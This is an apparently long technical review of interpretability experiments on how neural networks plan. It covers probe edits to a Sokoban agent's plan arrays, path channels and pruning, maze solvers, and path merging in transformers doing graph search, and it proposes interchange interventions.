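A wave is harder to see in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which solves 30×30 mazes from the Maze-Hard dataset. Rodrigues and Kang found that 24.7% of its routes were valid at the first of 16 steps and 88.7% at the second, after which the share levelled off at around 93%. Each step includes four updates of the low-level state and two of the high-level state, all using attention. Much of the route-finding could therefore take place within a single step.

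Other results also suggest that the model does most of its computation early. Rodrigues and Kang found that the share of valid routes changed little when they prevented either state from updating after the first step, or when they moved the high-level state from one step to another within the same maze. Their swaps between mazes may therefore have come too late to affect a frontier, and the low-level state may already have held something close to a finished route.

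Their Sudoku experiments suggest how to check this. When they copied in the high-level state from another puzzle, the model's answer shifted towards that puzzle's constraints and even changed some of the given digits. For mazes, measuring how much the altered route overlaps with the source maze's route would show whether the swap transferred that route or only damaged the original one.

There is no good evidence that this model contains a value map either. Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes to read each cell's distance to the goal, but considered the results unreliable because the distances varied too little in their test data. Other probes classified cells as on or off the best route with over 95% accuracy. But removing the directions found by probes affected the model about as much as removing random directions.

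In the related Tiny Recursive Model, changes spread too quickly to follow a frontier from one cycle to the next. When Miyanishi and Morimura added noise to one cell, most of the resulting change stayed within one step of that cell during a single high-level update, but by the next cycle only 3.9% of the change was that close, barely above chance. If the model has a frontier that moves one cell at a time, the frontier must advance many times within a cycle, and a researcher would have to intervene between the smaller updates within that cycle.

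Two solvers from November 2026 make the effect of a swap easier to predict. In *The Lagrangian Brain*, He and Wu (2026) describe planning as a wave from the goal that meets a wave from the present state. Their system finds shortest routes in mazes with 64 times the area of those it trained on. A mapping for this system would need two frontiers, and swapping only one should change where the waves meet.

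*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) presents a maze solver with a built-in value map. An earlier version fills dead ends, which isn't enough for Maze-Hard because its mazes contain loops. The new version adds 11 learned parameters and a layer of hidden units whose values fall by a fixed amount with each step away from the goal. After this layer settles, the solver uses it to choose between the two sides of a loop. The new version solves 99.9% of the test mazes after less than 30 seconds of training.

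Because the two stages are separate, a researcher could let the hidden layer settle, then replace it with the layer from a run on the same maze with a different goal. If the second stage uses the layer only as a map of distances, the solver should change its choice only at loops where the two goals favour different sides.

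## Editing a Sokoban agent's plan square by square

The swaps in maze solvers replaced either a network's whole state or its record of where the goal is. Researchers studying Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, made much smaller changes. They found an array where a trained agent stores its planned moves, one entry per square, and rewrote individual entries.

### Sokoban and the DRC agent

In the usual version of Sokoban, an agent on an 8×8 grid with walls has to push four boxes onto four targets. It moves one square at a time, and moving into a box pushes the box one square in the same direction. The agent can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. To push a box right, the agent has to stand to the left of the box, so it often has to walk around a box to change its direction.

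The agent in these experiments is a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three convolutional recurrent layers and runs all three in order, three times per move. Each pass through the layers is called a tick. Each layer has two grids, a cell state and a hidden state, with the same shape as the level and a vector of 32 activations for each square. The layer carries both grids over from tick to tick and from move to move. The design has no explicit search procedure or model of how moves change the board.

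The agent nevertheless behaves as if it searches. It solves more levels when researchers make it stand still for a few moves at the start, called thinking steps, while the network keeps running. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built levels in which the tempting first move, pushing a box onto a nearby target, blocks a corridor that leads to another box. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps. It needed two thinking steps to solve that many when the corridor was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. A search that covers a few squares per tick would produce this pattern.

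### An array of planned pushes

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read two arrays from the cell state. For each square, the first array gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square, or "never" if it won't do so again in the level. The second gives the direction of the agent's next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again.

Each probe has one vector of 32 numbers for each of the five classes, 160 numbers in all. It uses the same vectors at every square and reads only that square's activations. Giving it the surrounding 3×3 block barely improved its predictions, although the same change helped a lot when the probe read the agent's input instead of its activations. The agent therefore seems to store the plan entry for each square at the matching position in its activations.

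These arrays most resemble the route that a search returns at the end, rather than a frontier, visited set or value map. But the agent builds them gradually. When Bush and colleagues gave it five thinking steps, the decoded arrays predicted its later moves increasingly well over the 15 ticks, and in many examples partial routes extended forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The agent may therefore use the arrays to carry out a search as well as to store its result.

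### Steering the agent onto the longer route

To test whether the agent uses the arrays, Bush and colleagues edited them. They pushed a square's entry towards class k by adding the probe's vector for that class to the activations there:

g′ = g + w_k

The experiment used 25 levels of each of two types, rotated and reflected to make 200 of each. In Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one region, which the agent can reach by a short or a long route. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route in both types.

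Bush and colleagues added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route and a direction vector to one square at the start of the long route. This was the first square of the long route in Agent-Shortcut levels and the square where the box stood in Box-Shortcut levels. They repeated the "never" edits at every move, but repeated the direction edit only until the agent had stepped onto the edited square or pushed the box off it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the whole level by the long route.

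| Layer edited | Agent routes, probe vectors | Agent routes, random vectors | Box routes, probe vectors | Box routes, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors had about the same length as the probe vectors, and each figure is an average over five sets. For agent routes in layer 3, the random sets had a mean success rate of 28% with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so at least one set must have succeeded more than 60% of the time. Random vectors can succeed this often because the levels offer only two routes, so any disturbance that keeps the agent off the short route without disabling it counts as a success. The comparison is most convincing for box routes in layer 3, where random vectors hardly ever worked.

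Bush and colleagues also varied the strength of the edits. Very weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones lowered the success rate, probably because they pushed the activations outside their normal range. When they left out the "never" edits, success fell much more for agent routes than for box routes. Much of the effect on agent routes therefore came from closing off the short path, which is weak evidence about whether the network can complete a plan from one given step.

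The decoded plans are more informative on this point. In several levels, Bush and colleagues read the arrays after four moves, with and without the edit. In the edited runs, the arrays contained the long route. The network had filled in directions that fitted the edited ones, on squares where nobody had added any. The paper gives examples of this but doesn't measure how often it happens. By the fourth move, the agent has also moved and received new input, so some of the new entries could be a response to its new position.

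Bush and colleagues used another 200 levels to test edits that should improve the agent's plan. As in the corridor levels, the agent's usual first push blocks the way to another box, and the agent solves none of the 200 without thinking steps. The researchers wrote either the agent's step into the corridor, on the target square at the entrance, or a push that moves the nearby box out of the way, on that box's square. Both edits enabled the agent to solve levels it would otherwise have failed, but their success depended on the layer. In layer 2, writing the step was highly successful, while writing the push did no better than writing random vectors. In layer 3, writing the push worked much better than writing the step.

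These results are harder to explain as damage to the old plan, because the agent still had to solve the level. Of these experiments, the edit to the agent's step comes closest to testing search, because an entry on the target square changed what the agent did with a box on a different square.

### The smallest edit that changes an entry

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and used similar probes. When they added a fixed multiple of a probe's vector, their agent began to move at random. They instead calculated the smallest change that would raise the probe's score for the desired class to a chosen level, α. If h is the activations at a square and p is the probe's vector, the edited activations are

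h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h · p)

Suppose a square has only two activations, h = (1, 1), with p = (3, 4) and α = 12. The score h · p is 7, which is 5 too low, and ‖p‖² is 25. The edit adds (3, 4) × 5/25 = (0.6, 0.8), and the new activations, (1.6, 1.8), have a score of 12. Adding all of p would have raised the score to 32. If the score is already above 12, the formula changes nothing. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the other classes to 0.

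The edits were tested on moves from 1,000 medium-difficulty levels in a standard collection, rather than on levels designed for the test. Each edit was meant to change the agent's next action.

| Array edited | Average success | Best-case success |
|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The average covers 24,000 attempts. The best-case figure has 8,000 data points because it groups the three alternative directions for each move and counts the move as a success if at least one of them worked. If every attempt had succeeded independently at the average rate, three tries per move would have given 87% for box directions and 20% for agent directions, which is close to the best-case figures. The average is more comparable to interchange intervention accuracy, because both count only a particular outcome as a success.

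Agent directions had the larger effect in Bush and colleagues' experiment and the smaller one here. Differences between the levels probably explain much of this. In Bush and colleagues' Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent has to walk some distance before it reaches any box, and the researchers blocked the short path at every move. In ordinary levels the agent is often pushing a box, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent's own planned directions affect its moves only when it isn't pushing one.

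### Contradictory neighbouring squares

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that so many edits failed because each changed the entry at one square while the other squares still held the old plan, so the network had to act on contradictory information.

A small board shows how large the contradiction can be. A box is at (2,2), its target is at (2,5), and the only walls are at (3,3) and (3,4). The short plan pushes the box right three times. If the first push is down, the shortest route around the walls to the target is down twice, right three times and up twice.

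| Array | Box's square, (2,2) | Other squares on the short route | Other squares on the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short plan | right | right, right | all six "never" |
| Long plan | down | "never", "never" | down, right, right, right, up, up |
| Only the box's square edited | down | right, right | all six "never" |
| Short route also set to "never" | down | "never", "never" | all six "never" |

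Turning the short plan into the long one takes nine changes, and editing only the box's square makes one of them. The box would then move down to a square where the plan has no next push, while two squares it will never reach would still be marked "right". Setting the short route to "never", as Bush and colleagues did, removes those leftover entries, but the network still has to make the other six changes.

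The contradiction can extend beyond the neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues could read the plan from all three layers but edited one layer at a time, so the other two still held the short plan. An edited push may also conflict with the agent's planned steps. The agent has to stand at (1,2) to push the box down, but the old plan sends it to (2,1).

Repairing such a state may be the correct response for a network that plans well. Bush and colleagues found that the decoded plans often contain wrong or missing entries, which the agent almost always corrects over the following moves. A single altered entry looks much like one of these mistakes. A failed edit is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't use the entry, just as value iteration can use a swapped value and still overwrite it.

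Taufeeque and colleagues saw this kind of recovery in most cases when they stopped editing. In a nearly empty level, they wrote a roundabout route for a box during the first four moves, and the agent followed it. On the fifth move, without further edits, the agent switched to a shorter route. In another level, the agent had two equally good paths. Without an edit, it went right for three steps, came back and went left. Editing only the first move's plan could make it follow either path all the way. An edited plan may therefore last when the agent has no better plan to replace it.

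In five examples, Bush and colleagues removed a wall partway through a level, opening a shorter route for a box. The agent's plan changed to the new route in three examples and stayed the same in the other two. They suggest the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for alternatives. Their shortcut experiments can't show whether an edited plan would have lasted, because the "never" edits continued throughout the level.

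### Copying a plan from another level

Together, the two sets of experiments are strong evidence that the agent acts on these entries, but they are much weaker tests of whether it uses a search algorithm. As with the goal map, overwriting the plan should redirect the agent whatever procedure produced that plan. In an early version of their paper, Taufeeque and colleagues similarly consider the evidence for a plan conclusive but say that the same experiments provide very little evidence of search. They could not find several plans stored at once, or any values that would decide between them. A probe for the agent's expected reward explained 41% to 79% of the variation when it read single squares, but its output showed no sign of tracking the values of different plans.

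Both teams used edits rather than interchange interventions, and they scored success mainly by what the agent did. They predicted that the agent would follow the edited entries, but not what new array a particular algorithm would produce from the edited one.

An interchange intervention could use the board above. The base and source levels differ only in the target's position, which is (2,5) in the base and (4,2) in the source, so the source plan pushes the box down twice. The researcher lets both plans settle during thinking steps, then copies the activations at (2,2) from the source run into the base run once, in all three layers. If the copied entry stays in place and the network completes a plan around it, the agent should push the box down twice, right three times and up twice, a route that neither run contains. Three pushes to the right would mean that the swap had no effect or that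 the network had undone it. If the agent left the box at (4,2), the copied activations probably contained the source's target as well.

Copying only the part of the activations that lies along the probe's vectors would reduce that risk. A second source, with its target at (2,4), would provide a control, because its entry at (2,2) is also "right" and copying it should change nothing. The researcher would also have to check where the entry is stored, because Taufeeque and colleagues later found channels in their agent that were offset from the board by a few squares.

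After the swap, the agent should keep standing still so that its input doesn't change, and the researcher should decode the array after every tick. The score should cover only the eight entries that the swap did not copy. If the algorithm keeps an entry until the agent carries it out, all eight will change. If it recalculates every entry, they will end up as they were, with (2,2) returning to "right". The researcher has to choose between these algorithms before looking at the result, or either outcome could be counted as a success.

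Copying the source's activations at every square would test Taufeeque and colleagues' explanation for the failures. This swap also removes the leftover "right" entries at (2,3) and (2,4), and it leaves only five entries for the network to add, all after the box reaches (4,2). If contradictory neighbours are the main obstacle, the swap should produce the long route much more often than copying the box's square alone.

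## How changes spread through a Sokoban agent's direction channels

The probe experiments changed a plan without showing how the network had built it. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, studied the weights of the DRC agent from the 2024 paper. They traced how activation at one square raises or lowers activation at the next, then checked their account by changing individual squares. Some of their tests measure what happens at neighbouring squares, so these tests come closer than the probe edits to a single-cell intervention on search state.

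### One channel for each direction

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the agent's hidden state and found 20 that each track box pushes in a single direction. A strong activation at (2,3) in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. In some of these channels a planned push appears as a negative number, so "positive" below means in favour of the push.

Another 10 channels do the same for the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. Together with the channels already described, these make up the 59 path channels. The other 37 mark targets and boxes, hold the next action, or have no meaning the researchers could identify.

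The network stores its plans in two kinds of channel. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term channels cover moves about 10 to 50 ahead. If one box needs to go right from a square and another later needs to go down from it, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel at that square while the first push is pending, and a long-term channel holds the second push. After the first push, the suppression ends and the second push moves into the short-term "down" channel.

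To check these labels, the researchers edited channels at 10,000 moves and tried to make the agent act differently. An edit succeeded if the agent took any of the alternative actions they were targeting.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box and agent channels | 88.1% |
| Box directions, 2024 probes | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, 2024 probes | 20.7% |

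The 2024 figures are the best-case scores, so the comparison is fair, because both papers count a success if any alternative works. For boxes, the improvement is small and the confidence intervals overlap. For the agent's steps, it is large, but this way of scoring is generous. If an edit only made the agent move at random, the agent would still match at least one of three requested directions 58% of the time. The score for agent channels also includes moves on which the agent was pushing a box, and those channels have no effect on such moves.

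A second experiment tested whether the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a group's activations with those the network computes from the previous picture when it starts with an empty memory. This is an interchange intervention in which the source run uses the same level but has no history. Clearing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also cleared a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the share solved by 41.3%. The experiment shows where the memory is, but it tests only the prediction that performance will fall.

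Swapping plans between levels should include the hidden state, because replacing it with its average at the start of every move left no level solved. Doing the same to the cell state lowered performance by only 21%. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the box channels from the visible board and the agent's future moves, the correlation was 66%. They consider this a lower bound, partly because the channels also hold alternative plans that the agent later drops. Copying a channel would transfer those plans too.

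### How the weights build a path

A path grows from both ends, in five operations that overlap in time:

1. **Start.** The layers that read the picture activate squares next to boxes, in the directions a box could go, and squares from which a push would lead towards a target.
2. **Extend.** One set of weights copies activation to the next square in the channel's direction, and another copies it to the square behind. Paths therefore grow forward from boxes and backward from targets.
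3. **Turn.** Weaker weights pass activation to a channel for a different direction. Because they are weaker, a path turns mainly where it can no longer continue straight.
4. **Stop.** At walls, boxes and targets, negative contributions cancel the activation that would otherwise spill over.
5. **Compete.** Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so the strongest survives.

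In an idealised example, the board is open, the box is at (2,2) and the target is at (4,4). The box can go down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

| Stage | "Down" channel | "Right" channel |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2,2), (3,4) | (2,2), (4,3) |
| After one extension | (2,2), (3,2), (2,4), (3,4) | (2,2), (2,3), (4,2), (4,3) |
| After "down" wins | (2,2), (3,2) | (4,2), (4,3) |

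One extension completes both routes. The entry at (3,4) would also spread forward onto the target's square, but the target cancels it. The box's square now has both "down" and "right", but the box can move in only one of these directions.

Suppression can turn a small difference in activation into a decision. Suppose the two activations start at 0.6 and 0.5, and each update adds half their difference to the stronger one and subtracts the same amount from the weaker one. After three updates they are 0.95 and 0.15. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this mechanism on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route took over within about two moves, but when they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

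The network then turns the box's path into steps for the agent. The weights copy each "down" entry into an agent channel one square higher, where the agent has to stand to push the box down. The agent channels extend paths to connect these positions, and other channels pick out the next step.

Paths can grow by several squares between moves, so decoding the channels once per move would skip some intermediate steps. On a 20×20 board, paths grew 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four moves.

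The tips of the growing paths act somewhat like the frontier of a breadth-first search, but no channel group marks them separately or is a visited set. The network also plans for each box separately, whereas a textbook search of Sokoban would expand states of the whole board, including the positions of the agent and all four boxes. The comparisons with search algorithms below apply to the path of a single box.

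### Pruning a path at a wall

The weights that extend a path copy negative activation as well as positive. If the far end of a path becomes negative, the same weights carry the negative activation back along it, and the path disappears.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced this on a 20×20 level. A path growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight rather than turning, because the weights for continuing straight are stronger. It then met a wall, turned and met a second wall, where the activation at its end became negative. The negative activation spread back to the junction and weakened the straight branch, which let the other branch grow until it met the path from the box. When the researchers replaced the negative activations near the second wall with their absolute values, the pruning stopped, and the network planned a route through the wall.

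They then looked for similar events in 512 levels, selecting cases in which a planned entry lost more than half its activation in one step after a neighbouring square had become negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels (95% confidence interval ±5 percentage points), but in only 48.9% of cases in short-term channels. They point out that short-term channels also become negative when directions compete and when the network avoids pushes that would make a level unsolvable. Excluding those cases should raise the short-term figure, but they did not do so.

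The 85.1% may overstate the role of the negative signal. Making the neighbour positive removes that signal, but the extension weights also pass the neighbour's positive activation to the planned entry, which may have survived because of this added support. Setting the neighbour to zero would separate the two explanations. The test also covers only one link between two squares, so the evidence that pruning travels along a whole path comes mainly from the 20×20 level.

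Breadth-first search doesn't do this. When a branch reaches a dead end, it adds no more cells, but the cells leading to the dead end stay in the visited set. The same is true of ordinary bidirectional search, which runs one search from each end until they meet. If a researcher wrote the wall's square into the frontier, either algorithm might continue beyond the wall, but the entries for the cells leading up to it would not change.

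Value iteration carries a lowered value backward, but it would not erase the dead end, because each cell there would keep the value of turning around and reaching the goal another way. Depth-first search, which follows one branch and backtracks when it gets stuck, is a closer match for the pruning, although it does not normally grow paths from both ends.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a February 2023 experiment at FAR AI, which later ran the Sokoban studies. The experiment used a network designed by Bansal and colleagues and trained on 9×9 mazes. Over 40 iterations on a 33×33 maze, negative values in the output appeared to spread from dead ends, and positive values from the start and the goal. A junction seemed to stay unfilled until only one of its branches remained unfilled. It then became positive if any filled branch was positive, and negative otherwise.

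That account is based on pictures of the output, not on an intervention. If it is right, the maze solver eliminates every dead end from the start, whether or not a path has reached it. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, prunes a branch only after its own path has hit a wall.

### A race between two half-built paths

The most direct test of how the agent chooses a route used a level with one box, one target and two paths between them, 13 and 7 squares long. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote both paths into the network's starting state, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both, kept the 13-square path and pruned the shorter one. When they left out three squares of the long path and two of the short one, the network kept the short path.

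We can compare the algorithms on the same task if we treat the box as a piece that can move by itself along either path. For breadth-first search, the squares at the tips of the partial paths then form the frontier, and the squares behind them form the visited set.

| Method | Both paths two squares short | Long path three short, short path two |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search from the box | tie | 7 squares |
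| Bidirectional search, stopping at the first connection | tie | 7 squares |
| Bidirectional search, comparing total lengths | 7 squares | 7 squares |
| Value iteration | 7 squares | 7 squares |
| The network | 13 squares | 7 squares |

Breadth-first search accepts the first path to reach the target, without adding up lengths. Normally this gives the shortest route because every path starts from the same place at the same time. Here the long path has a head start of six squares, and both paths reach the target at the same time. The order in which the search expands its cells would then decide which path it accepts.

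Value iteration would choose the short path whatever false values the researchers wrote in, as long as it had time to correct them. With a reward of 1 at the target and a discount factor of 0.9, the value from the box's square is 0.9⁶ = 0.531 along the short path and 0.9¹² = 0.282 along the long one. Even if every square on the long path started with a value of 1, six updates would reduce the value of starting along it to at most 0.478, below the short path's 0.531. The agent could make six updates within a single move if each of its nine passes through a layer performed one.

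The first result therefore counts against value iteration and any search that compares total lengths. It is compatible with a search that takes the first connection, but only if that search has some rule for breaking ties. Taufeeque and colleagues say the network chose the long path because it reached the target with higher activation, which they attribute to the way the weights extend straight lines. In their account, the network has learned to complete a valid path quickly. It usually finds the shorter path because paths grow one square per convolution, so shorter paths usually finish first.

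All four algorithms predict the second result, so it can't distinguish between them. It does show that being one square closer can outweigh the long path's advantage in strength. A test with two squares missing from the long path and three from the short one would be more informative. A search that stops at the first connection would choose the 13-square path, while value iteration and a comparison of lengths would still choose the 7-square path.

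The experiment used one level, and the researchers set the starting states themselves instead of copying them from another run, so the outcome may depend on how strongly they wrote each path. An ordinary breadth-first search from the box would not have covered 11 squares of one path and only 5 of the other. An interchange version could take its activations from two source runs. In one, a wall blocks the short path, and the researcher records the long path when it is two squares from completion. In the other, a wall blocks the long path. Copying both recordings into a run with both paths open would give each path the strength it has in normal operation. The two recordings overlap at the box's square, so the researcher would have to choose what to put there, perhaps by testing each in turn.

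### Paths that fade on large boards

Activation weakens as a path gets longer. The agent trained on 10×10 boards (counting the outer walls), where boxes and targets are never far apart. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on larger boards with long zigzag corridors. It solved boards up to 15×15 but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. This is probably because the planned path fades with distance. In the later study, on a 40×40 version of the level with the two walls, the path faded after 10 to 15 squares, before reaching the other end.

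Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 let paths grow further. The agent then solved the 40×40 level and zigzag levels up to 25×25, though paths still faded on much larger boards. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere changed erratically from move to move.

A simple model gives the same pattern. If each extension keeps 80% of the previous square's activation, 3.5% remains after 15 squares. Weights 1.2 times as large would keep 96% per square, leaving 54% after 15 squares and 20% after 40. With weights 1.4 times as large, each square would have 112% of the previous one's activation, so activation would grow until it reached its limit, and a wall might no longer be able to cancel it.

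Breadth-first search has no such fading, since a cell 30 moves away enters the frontier as fully as a cell 3 moves away. In value iteration, values do shrink with distance, but exact arithmetic preserves their order, so the best move stays correct. In a swap experiment on the agent, a copied path may have no effect on a distant square simply because it fades on the way. Using a board no larger than those in training would avoid this problem.

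### The disagreement over plan values

The two papers reach different conclusions about whether the agent assigns values to its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense.

One reason was that their single-square reward probe failed to track separate plans. A probe that used the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the agent's own estimate of its future reward. But a probe that used only each channel's average over the board did nearly as well. The researchers think both probes were indirectly counting the squares the agent still had to step on, a number that almost determines the reward.

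The other reason came from A*, a standard search algorithm that first expands the states with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. If the agent searched in a similar way, levels that require A* to expand more states should also require more thinking steps from the agent. The researchers found at most a weak relationship. But this is poor evidence against search in general, because a convolutional network can extend many paths at once. Its thinking time would then depend more on the length of the solution than on the number of states. They also found that levels the agent solved only after more thinking tended to have longer optimal solutions.

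The later study treats the path activations as similar to values. Their strength determines which of two directions the network keeps, and a negative signal from a wall spreads along a path and weakens it. If so, the 2024 probes may have missed the values because they tested for expected reward, while the network stored a different quantity in the same activations as the plan.

Those numbers are not estimates of reward in the usual sense. In training, every step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, so a path with six more pushes should be worth at least 0.6 less. The network still kept the 13-square path. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the path channels do not capture plan length and that the preference for shorter routes comes from the weights that extend them. They have shown that activation strength helps decide between plans, but not that it rises and falls with a plan's expected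 reward.

A level where a box has two equally long paths, but one requires the agent to walk much further between pushes, could show whether expected reward or a race between box paths determines the choice. Expected reward would favour the path with less walking. The extra walking would not affect a race between box paths, unless signals from the agent channels influenced it.

The researchers' wording has varied. The 2025 title used the term "value function", but the abstract of Taufeeque and colleagues' 2026 ICLR paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, mentions only part of a transition model, a model of how moves change the board. The conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, use the phrase "sort of a value function". They also present the agent as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself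 optimises for a goal, although FAR AI's *Pacing Outside the Box* had cautioned in 2024 that the agent might not behave as a utility maximiser.

### Behaviour the account does not explain

The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain how the network determines when to switch boxes, or why moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape sometimes changes its plan to one that is no better. Paths also tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every possible direction, but only when the box and target are within 10 to 15 squares of each other.

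Some of this may depend on the 21 unlabeled channels, which seem to matter more on difficult levels. Swapping only the path channels would leave information from the base level in the unlabeled ones, which could pull the plan back towards that level.

The study also covers only one trained network. The researchers expect other DRC agents trained on Sokoban to work the same way, since several groups have trained agents with similar abilities, but they have not proved it.

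They also tried to write out the network's computation as an explicit causal graph, but list this among the methods that did not work well. An interchange test of the whole algorithm would need such a graph to specify what every path channel should contain after a swap. The five operations describe the direction of each effect but not how strong an activation will be a few ticks later, which is enough to predict that a path will grow or disappear, but not always which of two paths will win.

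## Transformers that store a set of reachable nodes at each position

In the Sokoban agent, a path grows by one square per convolution, but a search in a transformer can advance by more than one step per layer because attention can copy information between any two input positions. Researchers have studied this on graphs, where nodes replace grid cells and edges connect each node to those it leads to.

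In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles. The input lists the edges in random order, then gives a start and a goal, and the model has to name the next node on a path from the start to the goal. For example, if the edges are 8→3, 8→4, 3→6, 4→1 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6, the answer is 3. The model answers after a single pass through its layers, so it has to work out internally that 3 leads to the goal and 4 does not.

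Saparov and colleagues hypothesised that their model stores, for every node, a set of the nodes reachable from it, and extends all these sets at the same time. Breadth-first search, by contrast, keeps one frontier and one visited set for the start node.

### Merging sets along a chain

In the path-merging algorithm, each layer updates the set stored at every position that names a node. The position copies the set of a node at the outer edge of its own set and merges the two. If both sets cover r steps, the combined set covers 2r.

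Take a chain of eight nodes, 1→2→…→8, in which each set initially contains only its own node.

| After layer | Distance copied from | Set at node 1 | Set at node 4 | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 4 to 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 to 5 | 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 to 8 | 4 to 8 | up to 8 |

After four layers, node 1's set contains node 8, seven steps away. Breadth-first search would need seven updates.

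One of the trained models copied over the same distances as in the table. On 100 graphs with the goal nine steps ahead, nodes on the route copied mainly from one step away in layers 1 and 2, two steps away in layer 3 and four in layer 4. They copied from nodes nearer the start, so the set at each position would contain the nodes that can reach that position's node, instead of the nodes reachable from it. Another model copied in this direction in layers 1 and 4 but mostly in the opposite direction in layers 2 and 3. Saparov and colleagues suggest that the direction may depend on the random initial weights.

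### Rebuilding the computation from a trained model

To test the hypothesis, they reconstructed the model's computation separately for each input:

1. In the last layer, they set each attention weight into the final position to zero, and then to the largest weight in its row. They marked the weight as important if either change lowered the score of the model's answer by more than 0.4.
2. They did the same in the earlier layers. Here a weight was also important if changing it shifted the logarithm of an important last-layer weight by more than √d/20, where d is the width of the model.
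3. To find out why one position attended to another, they changed the input, either giving a node a name that appeared nowhere else or erasing the code for a token's position. They held the earlier attention weights fixed and recalculated how well the two positions matched. If the match changed by more than √d/10, it depended on that name or position.
4. They kept an attention operation only if earlier operations could have delivered the information it depended on, and if it contributed to the answer.

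They counted an input as explained if, for every node on the route, an unbroken series of merges carried information from that node's position in the first layer to the final position in the last layer. They tested 100 random graphs and 100 graphs at each lookahead from 1 to 19, where lookahead is the number of steps the model must search. The ranges below cover these 20 groups.

| Model trained on | Inputs explained | Merges that used the largest sets available |
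|---|---|---|
| Lookaheads up to 20, equally common | 92–99% | 69–86% |
| Lookaheads up to 12, equally common | 76–100% | 65–80% |
| Random graphs, mostly lookahead 1 or 2 | 43–100% | 15–63% |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0–5% | – |

The contrast with random weights shows that the method does not find path merging everywhere. But it still explained 88% of inputs at lookahead 5 for the model trained on random graphs, which had low accuracy at that lookahead. Merges along the route therefore don't guarantee that the merged sets determine the answer. The method also discards any important operation that is neither a merge nor a copy from a node reachable from the start or goal. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path merging.

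The researchers reported the explained share by lookahead, not by graph size, and all the models in the table were built for graphs of up to 41 nodes. Graph size did affect whether a model learned to search. When they trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each maximum size, the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the size rose. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models did not reliably learn from fewer examples. Larger models are also hard to analyse this way, because the number of runs grows with the square of the input length. A six-layer model with 128 input tokens needs about 98,000 runs per graph for each name or position that the researchers change.

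### Copying a set between two graphs

Saparov and colleagues never replaced a stored set with one from another input and then ran the rest of the model, and apparently nobody has done so since. Their renaming step compares two versions of the same graph, but it measures only how well two positions match, not what the model would do next.

A swap would give a much more specific prediction. Suppose the base graph contains the chain from 1 to 8 and a separate chain, 9→10→11→12. The source graph is the same except that 5→9 replaces 5→6 at the same position in the edge list. After layer 2, node 5's set is {5, 6, 7} in the base run and {5, 9, 10} in the source run. We copy the source set into the base run once. The table lists the nodes whose sets should then differ from those in the unaltered base run, for path merging and for a rule that copies only from the next node in the chain.

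| After layer | Path merging | Copying from the next node |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3, 5 | 4, 5 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |

Under path merging, the change reaches node 3 and then node 1 but skips nodes 2 and 4, which merge from node 6 instead of node 5. Node 1's set should then contain 9 to 12 but not 6 to 8, while node 2's set still contains 6 to 8. No ordinary run could produce this, since node 1 leads only to node 2. In general, a swapped set should affect only the positions that later merge from it, directly or through another position.

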